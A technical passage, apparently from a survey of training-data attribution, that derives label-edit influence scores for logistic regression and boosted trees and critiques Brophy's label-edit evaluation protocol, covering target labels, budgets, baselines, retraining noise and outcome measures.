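At the trained parameters, the gradients of the training loss balance out to zero. Relabelling a set $S$ of examples upsets this balance, because each example's old gradient gives way to a new one. Dividing the resulting imbalance by the curvature of the loss gives the approximate change in the parameters:

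$$\Delta\theta \;\approx\; -\frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1} \sum_{i \in S} \big[\nabla\ell(z_i^*) - \nabla\ell(z_i)\big]$$

Multiplying by the gradient of the test instance's loss turns the change in parameters into an estimated change in that loss:

$$I_{\mathrm{edit}}(S, z_e) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\ell(z_e)^{\top} H^{-1} \sum_{i \in S} \big[\nabla\ell(z_i) - \nabla\ell(z_i^*)\big]$$

For a single example, this equals the influence-function removal score of $z_i$ minus that of $z_i^*$. Brophy and colleagues use this rule for trees.

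*Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* credits the formula for sets to Warnecke and colleagues and to Kong and colleagues, and uses it to search for a flipping set. The paper's formula for the parameter change omits the leading minus sign that the derivation requires. The paper also replaces the gradient of the test loss with the gradient of the predicted probability, so the score estimates how much that probability will change. For a model with $p$ parameters, inverting the Hessian takes on the order of $p^3$ steps, and scoring all $n$ examples takes another $np^2$. On five data sets, the computation took at most 0.3 seconds per test instance on a laptop processor.

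The same paper gives some evidence that the conversion is worthwhile. It used logistic regression to classify movie reviews as positive or negative, then relabelled the top-ranked training reviews for each of 100 test reviews. Relabelling reviews chosen by the edit score changed the predicted probabilities more than relabelling the same number chosen by removal scores, by gradient similarity or at random. The evidence comes from one data set and one simple model, but the mathematics of logistic regression suggests a reason for the gap.

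### Why the example's own error cancels

In logistic regression with labels 0 and 1, the gradient of a training example's loss is $(p_i - y_i)\,x_i$, where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of label 1. The factor $p_i - y_i$ is the model's error on that example. Let $a_i = \nabla\ell(z_e)^{\top} H^{-1} x_i$, which measures how strongly a push along the features of example $i$ carries over to the test instance. The removal score is

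$$I(z_i, z_e) = \frac{1}{n}\,(p_i - y_i)\,a_i$$

For the edit score, the relabelled example's error is $p_i - y^*$, and subtracting it removes the prediction altogether:

$$I_{\mathrm{edit}}(z_i \to z_i^*, z_e) = \frac{1}{n}\,\big[(p_i - y_i) - (p_i - y^*)\big]\,a_i = \frac{1}{n}\,(y^* - y_i)\,a_i$$

With two classes, $y^* - y_i$ is always 1 or −1 for an example whose label changes. The size of a removal score depends on how badly the model fits the example, while the edit score depends only on the features and the direction of the change. The table shows this for an example whose label the analysts change from 1 to 0.

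| Predicted probability of label 1 | Size of factor in removal score | Size of factor in edit score | Edit relative to removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 1 | 50 times |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 | 10 times |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 times |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 1 | 1.1 times |

If the model gives an example's label a probability of 0.98 at the end of training, the example exerts a pull of only 0.02 on the model. Deleting the example removes that pull. Relabelling it also removes that pull, but adds one of 0.98 in the opposite direction, because the model is confidently wrong about the new label. Nearly all of the edit's effect therefore comes from the new label.

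This can reverse a ranking. Suppose two past applicants both have label 1. The model gives the first a probability of 0.98 and the second 0.60, and the first applicant's features carry over to the test instance three times as strongly. Their removal scores are in the ratio 0.06 to 0.40, which puts the second applicant well ahead, but their edit scores are in the ratio 3 to 1, which puts the first ahead. A list ranked for removal tends to start with examples the model fits badly, such as outliers and mislabelled records, and to rank lower the many typical examples that would have the largest effect if relabelled.

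The cancellation also holds for more than two classes, where the error is a list of probabilities with 1 subtracted at the entry for the true class. Subtracting the error for one class label from the error for another cancels the probabilities and leaves only a 1 and a −1. Under squared error the factor is again $y^* - y_i$, but labels can be any number, so an example whose label is far from the target gets a higher edit score than one whose label is close.

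### BoostIn becomes a measure of shared leaves

A similar cancellation happens in boosted trees. It follows in a few lines from Brophy and colleagues' rule and the formula for BoostIn, though Brophy and colleagues do not report it.

BoostIn relies on the direct effect $d_{t,i}$ of example $i$ on its leaf in tree $t$. The example's label enters this quantity only through the gradient $g_i$, which under logistic loss is $p_i - y_i$. The second derivative, $p_i(1-p_i)$, is the same for either label, so every term that contains it drops out of the difference between the old and the relabelled record:

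$$d_{t,i} - d_{t,i}^{*} \;=\; -\,\frac{\eta\,(g_i - g_i^*)}{\sum_{j \in l} h_j + \lambda} \;=\; -\,\frac{\eta\,(y^* - y_i)}{\sum_{j \in l} h_j + \lambda}$$

Putting this into the BoostIn score gives

$$I_{\mathrm{BoostIn}}^{\mathrm{edit}} \;=\; (y^* - y_i)\,\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t \cdot \frac{\eta\, g_e^{(t)}}{\sum_{j \in l} h_j + \lambda}$$

where $s_t$ again picks out the trees in which the two examples share a leaf. The slope of the test instance's loss, $g_e^{(t)}$, keeps the same sign throughout training, because a predicted probability never passes 0 or 1. Among examples whose labels will change, the ranking therefore depends only on which leaves they share with the test instance, and each shared leaf has a weight that is the same for every example in it. TreeSim ranks examples of one class in the same way, with different weights.

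The weight has a simple form in a typical case, where the test instance has label 1 and the $m$ examples in a leaf all have the same predicted probability $p$ as the test instance. If we ignore $\lambda$, the slope has size $1 - p$ and the denominator is $m\,p(1-p)$, so the weight is $\eta/(mp)$. As training raises $p$ from 0.5 towards 1, the weight falls only from $2\eta/m$ to $\eta/m$. BoostIn's edit score is then close to a count of shared leaves, each weighted by the inverse of its size. In the kernel that Brophy describes, each shared leaf is weighted by the inverse square of its size. A leaf of 10 examples therefore counts ten times as much as a leaf of 100 in BoostIn and a hundred times as much in TreeSim.

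If the model fits some examples in a leaf much better than others, the weight depends on the total curvature of the leaf's examples, and the resemblance to TreeSim weakens. Even then, an example's own error affects its score only through its small contribution to that total. BoostIn should pick much the same records as TreeSim for label edits, but there is much less reason to expect the two to agree on removals.

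### A leaf of ten examples

Editing a label can change a prediction much more than deleting the example. For instance, if a leaf predicts the average of its labels and holds nine examples labelled 1 and one labelled 0, it predicts 0.9. Changing one label from 1 to 0 leaves eight ones among ten examples, and the prediction falls to 0.8. Deleting one of the examples labelled 1 leaves eight ones among nine, and the prediction falls only to 0.889, so the edit has nine times the effect of the deletion.

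| Examples changed | Prediction after edits | Prediction after removals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.889 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.833 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.800 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.500 |
| 9 | 0.0 | 0.000 |

It takes five label edits or nine removals to bring the prediction below 0.5. All nine examples labelled 1 have to be removed, because even one would tie with the single example labelled 0 and leave the prediction at 0.5.

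Each edit lowers the prediction by 0.1, while the effect of each removal grows from 0.011 for the first to 0.5 for the ninth. Multiplying the first removal's effect by nine gives an estimated prediction of 0.8 after nine removals, but the leaf predicts 0.

### Edits add up when the trees stay fixed

The steady 0.1 per edit is not special to a single leaf. Geertsema and Lu prove that for a boosted model trained with squared error, with the splits held fixed, every prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels:

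$$\hat y_e = \sum_{j=1}^{n} k_{e,j}\, y_j$$

The AXIL weights $k_{e,j}$ depend on the trees and the learning rate, and not on the labels. The proof follows the model as it grows. The starting value is the average label, which is a weighted sum of labels. Each tree then takes the current residuals, replaces each one with the average in its leaf, multiplies by the learning rate and adds the result to the output. Averaging, scaling and adding all turn weighted sums into weighted sums, so the property survives every tree. In matrix form, with one row of weights for each training example,

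$$K_t = K_{t-1} + \eta\,W_t\,(I - K_{t-1})$$

where $W_t$ is the operation that averages within the leaves of tree $t$, $I$ is the identity matrix, and every entry of $K_0$ is $1/n$. A new applicant's weights follow from the same recursion, using the leaves that the applicant reaches.

If the analysts give a set $S$ of examples the target label, the prediction changes by exactly

$$\Delta \hat y_e = \sum_{j \in S} k_{e,j}\,(y^* - y_j)$$

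The effects of individual edits add up exactly, with no interaction between them. For this class of models, finding the 20 edits that lower a prediction most therefore doesn't require checking every possible set. It is enough to calculate 1,000 products and take the 20 most negative. None of the other $3 \times 10^{41}$ sets can lower the prediction further, as long as the splits stay the same.

In the four-record model from the previous section, the new applicant's weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. Record 1 is the only good risk, so the prediction is 0.5. Relabelling either record 2 or record 3 as good raises the prediction by 0.25, and relabelling both raises it by 0.5. The effects of deleting the same records do not add up. If the starting average is also recalculated, deleting either record raises the prediction by 0.208, but deleting both raises it by 0.375, which is less than the sum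 of the separate effects, 0.417. This is because deletion changes the number of examples in each leaf, and therefore the weights of all the remaining examples.

Linear regression has the same property, since its predictions are also weighted sums of the training labels. So do random forests, if their splits stay fixed. Geertsema and Lu perturbed training labels and compared each method's scores with the resulting changes under fixed trees. AXIL's scores matched exactly, as its construction guarantees, but those of BoostIn, TREX and LeafInfluence generally did not. These three methods were designed to estimate other quantities, so the mismatch is a reason to convert their scores before testing them on labels. It does not show that they fail at their own task.

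### Where the edit score goes wrong

Most of the classification models in the label-edit test use logistic loss, for which the exact sum no longer holds. Geertsema and Lu show that it fails even before the first tree. A classifier of this kind starts from the log-odds of the average label, which are not a weighted sum of labels. With nine ones among ten training labels, the starting value is 2.20. The first edit from one to zero lowers it by 0.81, the second by 0.54 and the third by 0.44. Later trees could restore the exact sum only by cancelling this nonlinearity exactly. They are more likely to add to it, because the second derivatives in each leaf's denominator depend on predictions that earlier edits have changed.

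A first-order score ignores this curvature, and the error can be large even for a handful of edits. For example, a logistic model with only an intercept, trained on the same ten labels, predicts 0.9 for everyone. The influence formula estimates that each edit lowers the log-odds by 1.11 and each removal by 0.11. The table compares the resulting predictions with those of a refitted model.

| Change to the ten labels | Influence formula | Refitted model |
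|---|---|---|
| 1 edit | 0.748 | 0.800 |
| 2 edits | 0.494 | 0.700 |
| 5 edits | 0.034 | 0.400 |
| 1 removal | 0.890 | 0.889 |
| 9 removals | 0.768 | 0.000 |

By the formula, two edits are enough to bring the prediction below 0.5, but it actually takes five. The formula overestimates the effect of the edits because it uses the curvature at the original prediction of 0.9, where the loss is fairly flat and a small push moves the parameter a long way. As the edits bring the prediction towards 0.5, the curvature rises and each further edit moves the parameter less. For removals, the formula instead underestimates the effect and misses the collapse at the end.

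This kind of overestimate doesn't change the ranking if every edit score is too large by a similar factor, so the test still edits the right records. The ranking becomes less accurate when some edits interfere with each other more than others do. For example, if twenty of the top records share the same few leaves, each has less effect once the others have changed. In models with many parameters and a non-convex loss, such as large neural networks, even the first step is uncertain. Geertsema and Lu define a general version of the AXIL weights for any differentiable model, as the rate at which each prediction responds to each training label, but leave open how well it predicts the effect of fully changing a label.

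Retraining can also change the splits, which affects every score that assumes fixed trees, including the exact ones. In the Adult experiment of Sharchilev and colleagues, such changes ruined LeafRefit's ranking for removals, and Brophy found that deleting one or a few examples often causes them. Label edits probably disturb the splits more than deletions do. Under logistic loss, if the predictions stay the same, an edit shifts one of the gradient sums that determine a split by 1, while deleting an example whose label has a predicted probability of 0.98 shifts it by 0.02.

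Several hundred changed labels may also fall in one small region of the data, because a good ranking favors records that share many leaves with the test instance. Retraining can then put a new boundary through that region. The test instance's prediction changes more than it would with fixed trees if the instance lands on the same side as the edited records, but may hardly change if it lands on the other side.

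## Running the test: target label, budget, retraining and scoring

Once every training example has an edit score, the tester must still choose which label to assign, how many labels to change, how often to retrain and how to measure the outcome. Brophy's thesis describes the fullest version of the test for boosted trees, and a few of its rules have side effects that matter when interpreting the results.

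### The full protocol

Brophy uses 22 tabular data sets: 13 with two classes, one with more than two, and eight with numerical labels. If a data set has no standard training/test split, a random 80 per cent of its examples form the training set. Brophy trains a model on every data set with each of four GBDT programs (LightGBM, XGBoost, CatBoost and Scikit-learn).

1. Pick 100 test instances at random, and score every training example for each of them.
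2. Rank the training examples from the most positive score down.
3. Give the top 0.1 per cent of the training examples the target label, retrain, and record the change in the loss on the test instance. Do the same for 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 per cent.
4. Average the change over the 100 test instances, and rank the attribution methods by the result.
5. Average these ranks over the five budgets, the four GBDT programs and the data sets.

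The loss is logistic loss for classification and squared error for regression. The project's README, on Ecosyste.ms' *tree-influence* page, shows the same sorting order, largest score first. It also lists exact versions of three of the programs (LightGBM 3.2.1, XGBoost 1.6.1 and CatBoost 0.26). Anyone repeating the test should use the same versions, since a later release may choose splits differently.

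Each ranking needs 100 × 5 = 500 retrainings per data set and program, or 2,000 with all four programs. With nine rankings, one from each of the eight methods and one in random order, a complete run on 22 data sets would take 396,000 retrainings. Brophy ran LeafRefit and LeafInfluence only on the 13 smaller data sets because they are too slow for the others. This lowers the total to about 360,000, not counting the models that LOO and SubSample train to produce their scores.

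Boosted trees train quickly enough to make repeated retraining practical. LOO took 3,250 seconds on the Taiwanese credit data, a little over a tenth of a second per model, so 500 retrainings take about a minute. Retraining a large language model 500 times would be infeasible.

### Choosing the target label

Brophy's target label is a class other than the one the model predicts for the test instance. If the data set has more than two classes, the label is chosen at random from the other classes.

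Work on image classifiers has instead used the runner-up, the class to which the model gives the second-highest probability. This makes the edits more effective. Suppose a batch of edits lowers the test instance's output for its true class by a small amount $\delta$, before the conversion to probabilities, and raises its output for the target class by the same amount. The loss then rises by about

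$$(1 - p_{\text{true}} + p_{\text{target}})\,\delta$$

where the $p$ terms are the model's current probabilities for the two classes. If the model gives a picture of a dog 0.55 for "dog", 0.30 for "cat" and 0.02 for "truck", relabelling dogs as cats raises the loss by 0.75δ and relabelling them as trucks raises it by 0.47δ. The difference is larger if the aim is to change the predicted class. Edits to "cat" close the gap between dog and cat from both sides, while edits to "truck" only pull "dog" down, so they need to be about twice as strong before "cat" overtakes it.

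With ten classes, a randomly drawn target label is the runner-up one time in nine. Every attribution method must therefore use the same target label for the same test instance, or a lucky draw will look like a better ranking. This rule has little effect on Brophy's overall averages, because only one of the data sets has more than two classes.

Editing an example that already has the target label changes nothing. The conversion in the previous section gives such an example an edit score of zero, which ranks it below every example with a positive score. Removal scores don't account for the target label, so SubSample, which probably uses them unconverted, can rank such an example near the top by chance and waste part of the budget on it. Analysts could easily skip these examples and count only labels that change.

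### Predictions that were already wrong

A more serious problem arises when a two-class model misclassifies the test instance, because the opposite of its prediction is then the true label. If the model wrongly rates a good credit risk as bad, relabelling similar records as "good" corrects the prediction and lowers the loss, but the protocol is meant to find edits that raise it. On Diabetes, where the models are about 65 per cent accurate, this affects roughly a third of the test instances.

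In these cases, the formula in the previous section never gives a positive BoostIn score for changing a record's label to the test instance's true label. Records that already have that label score zero, as do records that share no leaves with the test instance. BoostIn therefore ranks these records first, and changing them has little or no effect. If TREX and TreeSim use unconverted removal scores, they also rank records with the true label first, with the same result.

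LeafRefit and LeafInfluence can still produce some positive scores because an edit may affect the test instance indirectly through later trees. LOO can too, because an edit may change the splits. These three methods therefore lead to label edits on test instances where the others lead to almost none, so the comparison between the two groups partly depends on how often the model is wrong.

The wrong predictions also distort comparisons with random choice. Suppose a method raises the loss by an average of 0.20 on the 65 instances that the model gets right and leaves it unchanged on the other 35. Random edits raise the loss by an average of 0.02 on the first group and lower it by 0.03 on the second. Over all 100 instances, the average increase is 0.13 for the method and 0.0025 for random edits, so the method appears to be 52 times as effective. On the 65 instances with correct predictions, it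 is 10 times as effective.

Brophy's stated rule makes no exception for wrong predictions, although the experiment scripts may contain one. Testers can fix this in two simple ways. They can set the target to the opposite of the true label, so that successful edits always raise the loss. For the wrongly rejected applicant, this means relabelling records as "bad" and making the rejection more confident, which tests the ranking but is an odd way to explain the mistake. Or they can keep the target opposite to the prediction and replace the true label with the predicted one in both the scores and the loss. The test is then about which labels keep the model from changing its actual decision, which is closer to what the bank wants to know.

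### Numerical labels and the position of zero

For regression, Brophy's target is $0.5\,\bar y$ if the model's prediction for the test instance is above the mean training label $\bar y$, and $1.5\,\bar y$ otherwise. This is meant to pull the prediction towards the other side of the mean, but the strength of the pull depends on where the label scale has its zero.

Temperature shows the problem. The same set of labels, with a mean of 15 °C, has different targets in different units:

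| Unit | Mean label | Low target | High target | Targets in °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celsius | 15 | 7.5 | 22.5 | 7.5 and 22.5 |
| Fahrenheit | 59 | 29.5 | 88.5 | −1.4 and 31.4 |
| Kelvin | 288.15 | 144.1 | 432.2 | −129 and 159 |

Under squared error, adding a constant to every label adds it to every prediction, so a model trained in kelvins is equivalent to one trained in degrees Celsius. But the test would use mild edits for one and absurd edits for the other. If the labels are centred to have a mean of zero, both targets are zero and every edit moves a label to the mean. If the mean is negative, the rule pushes predictions in the wrong direction. With a mean of −10 and a prediction of −8, the target is −5, which pulls the prediction further above the mean.

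A target two standard deviations from the mean would not depend on where zero is or on the unit. A percentile of the training labels, such as the 10th or 90th, would also avoid this dependence and would always lie within the range of the data.

Neither change fixes the regression version of the wrong-prediction problem. For example, if the mean label in a data set is 8 and a test instance has a true label of 10 and a prediction of 12, the target is 4, so effective edits lower the prediction. The squared error falls from 4 to 0 as the prediction reaches 10, and it exceeds its starting value only after the prediction drops below 8. If a model overestimates about as often as it underestimates, the target initially pulls the prediction towards the true label for roughly half of all test instances.

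For such an instance, a first-order edit score is positive only for edits that raise the prediction, which in this example means edits to records with labels below 4. TreeSim, by contrast, treats two examples in regression as having the same label if both labels lie on the same side of the model's prediction for the test instance. Its top-ranked records here have labels below 12, and most of them are probably above 4, so editing them lowers the prediction and, at first, the loss. A better rule would place the target on the opposite side of the prediction from the true label. With a prediction of 12 and a true label of 10, the target would be well above 12.

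### How many labels to change

Brophy's budgets are shares of the training set, so the number of edited labels varies greatly between data sets.

| Data set | Training examples | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 800 | 1 or 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Taiwanese credit | 24,000 | 24 | 120 | 240 | 480 |
| Twitter | about 200,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |

The smallest budget for German credit is 0.8 of a label, so rounding decides whether the test changes anything.

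Setting the budget as a share of the training set makes sense for comparing data sets, because the effect of an edit on a leaf depends on how many examples the leaf holds. If every tree has 31 leaves, LightGBM's default limit, an average leaf holds about 26 of the German credit records or 6,450 of the Twitter ones, and a 2 per cent budget equals 62 per cent of a leaf in both cases. A fixed budget of 20 edits would equal 78 per cent of a leaf for German credit but only 0.3 per cent for Twitter, where the effect would probably be too small to measure. However, larger data sets often support larger trees. With 250 leaves per tree, the average Twitter leaf holds 800 examples, and the 2 per cent budget of 4,000 edits is enough to fill five of them.

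Fixed counts are closer to how people use attribution, because an analyst can read 20 records to understand one prediction but won't read 4,000. A method could be excellent at finding the 4,000 labels that jointly support a prediction but poor at choosing the 20 most important. Four of Brophy's five budgets are 0.5 per cent or more, so for large data sets the average rank mostly reflects performance on sets of hundreds or thousands of labels. Adding budgets of 1, 5, 20 and 100 labels would show whether the same methods do well on lists short enough to read.

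The results at the five budgets are not independent, because each set of edits contains all the smaller ones, so a bad choice at the top of the ranking affects every budget. The protocol calculates the ranking once, on the original data. When Brophy recalculated the scores after each removal in a separate experiment, every method except random choice improved. Recalculation might also help with label edits, especially where the top examples share leaves and each edit weakens the next, but it multiplies the computation needed for scoring by the number of edits.

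### What to compare a ranking with

Brophy's baseline chooses training examples at random by giving each one a random score. This is a weak baseline for label edits because many of the chosen examples already have the target label, so the edit leaves them unchanged.

In the German credit data, 70 per cent of applicants are good risks and 30 per cent are bad. If the model correctly rejects a bad risk, the target label is "good", and relabelling 16 randomly chosen records changes only about five labels because the rest are already "good". Choosing the 16 at random from the bad risks changes all of them. This second baseline uses no information about the applicant beyond the label, yet it changes more than three times as many labels.

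The gap can be much larger for a rare class. Suppose 50 of 1,000 training examples are positive, and the model correctly classifies a positive test instance. With a budget of 20, random choice changes about one positive label, while choosing among the positives changes 20. One such edit lowers a boosted classifier's starting log-odds, before any trees are added, by 0.02. Twenty edits lower them by 0.53, about 25 times as much. For a negative test instance, about 19 of the 20 labels changed by random choice are negative, so the two baselines are almost equal.

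Brophy and colleagues use the name RandomSL for random choice among training examples with the test instance's label, but they report it only for removal. It is a fairer baseline for label edits than plain random choice, which a ranking may beat just by picking examples of the relevant class. That requires no attribution method. Comparing the ranking with RandomSL tests whether it also picks the examples within that class that matter most to this prediction.

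RandomSL needs adjusting if the target label is the opposite of the prediction. For a misclassified test instance in a two-class problem, the training examples that share the test instance's label already have the target label, so RandomSL changes nothing. Choosing at random among all the examples that don't have the target label avoids this. A similar rule works for regression if the random edits push the prediction in the same direction as the edits made by the methods under test. Feature distance, which Cadamuro, Gilad-Bachrach and Zhu used as a comparison for flight delays, is an even stronger baseline because it finds similar examples without using the model.

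### Retraining noise

With some settings, GBDT training uses all the records and features for every tree and makes no random choices, so retraining on the same data returns the same model and one retraining per edit is enough. Other settings sample records or features at random. The change in loss after editing labels then reflects both the edits and chance, as it does for neural networks.

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, write the output of a training run on data set $S$ as

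$$f(S,\xi) = F(S) + \varepsilon(S,\xi)$$

where $\xi$ stands for the random choices made during training, $F(S)$ is the average output over many runs, and $\varepsilon$ is the deviation of this particular run. They trained models on many random subsets of three data sets and compared the variance between runs on the same subset with the variance in $F$ between subsets. The median ratio was 3.43 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for the language model BERT on a question-answering task, and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. So for the image classifier, chance moved the output more than the choice of training data did. A label-edit test with a small budget could have an even worse ratio, since changing 20 labels usually has a smaller effect than swapping a large part of the training set.

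A useful control is to retrain on the original labels with new random seeds, which shows how much the loss changes without any label edits. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports this kind of check for fine-tuned language models, changing only the seed, which determined the starting values of the added parameters and the order of the data. The differences between runs were about twice as large as the error bar usually reported in such work.

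Suppose the loss on a test instance varies between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.05$, both before and after the edits. With $R$ runs on each version of the data, the difference between the two average losses has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/R}$. One run on each version gives a standard error of 0.07, which is too large to detect a true effect of 0.04. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 takes 13 runs on each version, so testing claims about a single test instance requires many seeds.

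An average over many test instances is different. Let $\sigma_b$ be the standard deviation of the true effect between instances, and let $Q$ be the number of instances. Leaving aside the noise in the original model, the variance of the average effect is

$$\frac{1}{Q}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{R}\right) = \frac{R\,\sigma_b^2 + \sigma^2}{N}, \qquad N = QR$$

For a fixed number of retrainings $N$, this is smallest when $R = 1$. To estimate an average effect, it is better to use a retraining on a new test instance than on a second seed for an old one.

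Testers need to take more care with the original model because all the test instances share it. As Vary and colleagues note, a single training run produces errors that are correlated across its predictions, so averaging over 100 instances may not remove them. Testers should train the original model several times, which adds little computation because every method and budget can use the same runs. If they only want to know which of two methods raises the loss more on the same instances, the original loss cancels out.

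The average can also miss an example's effect on the spread between training runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat the result of training as a distribution of models and define an example's influence as the change in that distribution. In one regression task, removing a certain training point shifted the average prediction only modestly but sharply increased the spread between runs. A ranking by average effect put a different point first. They also found images of handwritten digits whose removal changed the variance of an output a lot but its mean very little.

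The same could happen with label edits. Suppose four runs on the original data give losses of 0.28, 0.29, 0.31 and 0.32 for a credit applicant, and four runs on the edited data give 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.50. Both averages are 0.30, so the usual measure shows no effect, but the applicant's rating now depends heavily on the random seed. The Wasserstein distance, one of the measures Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose, captures this change. For two equal-sized samples of a single number, it pairs the values in order of size and takes the root mean square of the differences, which is 0.14 here.

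*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) concludes from this research that the quantity of interest should be defined separately from the calculation that approximates it. For most label-edit tests, that quantity is the difference in average loss over training runs. Reports should give the number of seeds, the standard deviation across seeds with and without the edits, and a confidence interval over test instances. Claims about data sets in general need a confidence interval over data sets, as in Brophy's comparison of average ranks.

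### Measuring the outcome

Brophy's main measure, the average rank, accounts for differences in scale between data sets. A squared error in dollars can run into the millions, while a logistic loss is often below 1, so an average of the raw changes would depend mostly on one data set. Ranks avoid this but discard the size of the differences between methods. If method A raises the loss by 0.11, 0.11 and 0.10 on three data sets and method B raises it by 0.10, 0.10 and 0.90, A has the better average rank even though B's total increase is more than three times as large. Ranks also depend on which other methods are in the comparison.

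The scale problem remains within each data set, because Brophy averages over test instances before ranking the methods. Logistic loss has no upper limit, so a few instances can dominate that average. If the loss rises by 0.05 on 99 instances and by 5 on one, that one instance accounts for about half of the average increase. Reporting the median, or the share of instances on which one method beats another, would show whether a result depends on a few extreme cases.

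Brophy also reports the increase in loss relative to random choice, and combines the data sets with a geometric mean, so ratios of 2 and 50 average to 10. This keeps the size of the effect and removes the units. However, the ratio becomes unstable when random edits barely change the loss, as in the Diabetes-style calculation above. The scale for label edits in Brophy's results has marks at 20 and 40 times random, compared with 1 to 3 for removal, and some of that difference may come from the weak baseline. Dividing by the effect of RandomSL would be more informative.

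For classification, the flip rate is easier to interpret. It is the share of test instances whose predicted class changes after the edits. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* searches for a small set of training labels whose change would flip a prediction. A flip corresponds to a change in a real decision, such as whether to grant a loan, and extreme losses cannot distort the flip rate. But the rate depends on how close each prediction was to the threshold. Moving a probability from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a success, while moving it from 0.99 to 0.55 does not. A low flip rate may therefore mean that the model was confident, and noise can flip borderline cases without any edits.

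All three measures use only the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by a thousand would not change a method's result. *MAGIC* (2025) sets attribution the harder goal of predicting a model's output from the choice of training data. Testing such predictions requires comparing the predicted change in output with the observed one.

The usual measure of this kind is the linear datamodeling score. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *dattri*, explain that most attribution methods assume that effects add up, so the scores of the examples in a subset can predict the output of a model trained on it. Testers train models on many random subsets and calculate the correlation between predicted and actual outputs. The label-edit version would draw $M$ random sets of examples, change their labels, retrain, and correlate the observed change in loss with

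$$\hat\Delta(S) = \sum_{i \in S} I_{\mathrm{edit}}(z_i \to z_i^*, z_e)$$

across the $M$ sets. In a two-class problem where each edit flips the label, the same retrained models can serve every test instance and every attribution method. A hundred sets would then take 100 retrainings per data set and program, compared with 4,500 for nine rankings under Brophy's protocol.

Retraining noise lowers this correlation. If $\lambda$ is the ratio of noise variance to signal variance, Vary and colleagues show that averaging $R$ runs per subset gives an expected correlation of

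$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation without noise. With the three ratios they measured, a method whose predictions correlate perfectly with the average outputs would score as follows:

| Runs per subset | CIFAR-10 images | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

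With a single run per subset, even a perfect method could thus score a correlation of 0.48 on the image data. Adding subsets does not help, because the noise lowers the correlation's expected value. Vary and colleagues correct for this by training at least twice on each subset, estimating the noise variance from the differences between runs, and subtracting it from the variance of the observed outputs. Using two runs per subset, they reproduced the standard five-run score at the same accuracy with two to five times fewer retrainings.

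Deng and colleagues tested nine attribution algorithms on neural networks. None clearly beat random scores at predicting the effect of removing a single example, but six did at predicting the outputs of models trained on subsets of the training data. The effect of one example is small compared with the noise, so a test that changes only one label may fail to distinguish good methods from bad ones.

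A method can have a perfect correlation and still predict the wrong effect sizes. If it overestimated every effect by the same factor, much as the influence formula overestimated the edits in the previous section's ten-label example, its correlation would still be 1. Rank correlation, the usual choice for the linear datamodeling score, ignores even the relative sizes. To check the actual amounts, testers need to report the average prediction error, or fit a line to the observed changes against the predicted ones and check whether its slope is close to 1 and its intercept close to 0.

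Random sets rarely contain many of the examples that matter most to a given prediction, so a method can score a good correlation on them and still choose its top 20 examples poorly. Drawing some sets mainly from the top of each method's ranking would test its predicted effects where the actual effects are largest and edits are most likely to interfere with one another. Those sets would need separate retrainings for each test instance, which would lose much of the compute saved by sharing retrainings across instances.

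## Which methods do well on small and large data sets

In Brophy and colleagues' label-edit test, LeafRefit has the best average rank on the 13 data sets where it was practical to run. For larger data they recommend TREX or TreeSim, which need far less computing time. The evidence for this second recommendation is weaker, because it comes from results that combine all 22 data sets instead of the larger ones alone.

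### The 13 smaller data sets

LeafRefit ranks first, followed by LeafInfluence, TREX and TreeSim, and then BoostIn. SubSample and LeafInfSP rank lower still. LeafRefit's lead is clearest for models built with XGBoost and CatBoost.

LeafRefit applies the actual label change and follows its effect through every later tree, whereas LeafInfluence extrapolates from a very small change. CatBoost may help LeafRefit further because, by default, all nodes on the same level of a CatBoost tree split on the same condition. Each split then depends on the whole training set, so a few edits are less likely to alter it and violate the assumption that the tree structure stays fixed. XGBoost doesn't have this constraint, so it cannot fully explain LeafRefit's performance.

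Some of LeafRefit's lead may come from misclassified test instances, where the protocol favours it over BoostIn and probably over TREX and TreeSim (see the previous section). Repeating the comparison on only the correctly classified test instances would show how much of the lead remains.

BoostIn does better than its rank suggests, since it raises the loss nearly as much as LeafInfluence and TreeSim. The algebra of edit scores predicts the similarity between BoostIn's and TreeSim's results.

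BoostIn's closeness to LeafInfluence is more surprising, because BoostIn adds up effects during training, while LeafInfluence estimates how the finished model would settle after a small change. In their clothing-image experiment, Li and colleagues found almost no correlation between rankings based on a single training step and rankings based on letting the model settle again. If the same holds for trees, BoostIn and LeafInfluence may choose quite different records that raise the loss by similar amounts.

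LeafInfSP trails BoostIn even though their formulas are nearly identical. The edit-score algebra suggests why. Under logistic loss, both methods give each shared leaf a weight, and the weights depend on how far training had progressed when the program added the tree. Take a test instance with label 1 whose predicted probability ends at 0.95, and suppose the $m$ examples in each shared leaf have the same probability as the test instance at that stage. In units of $\eta/m$, and ignoring $\lambda$, the weights are:

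| Probability when the tree is added | BoostIn | LeafInfSP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

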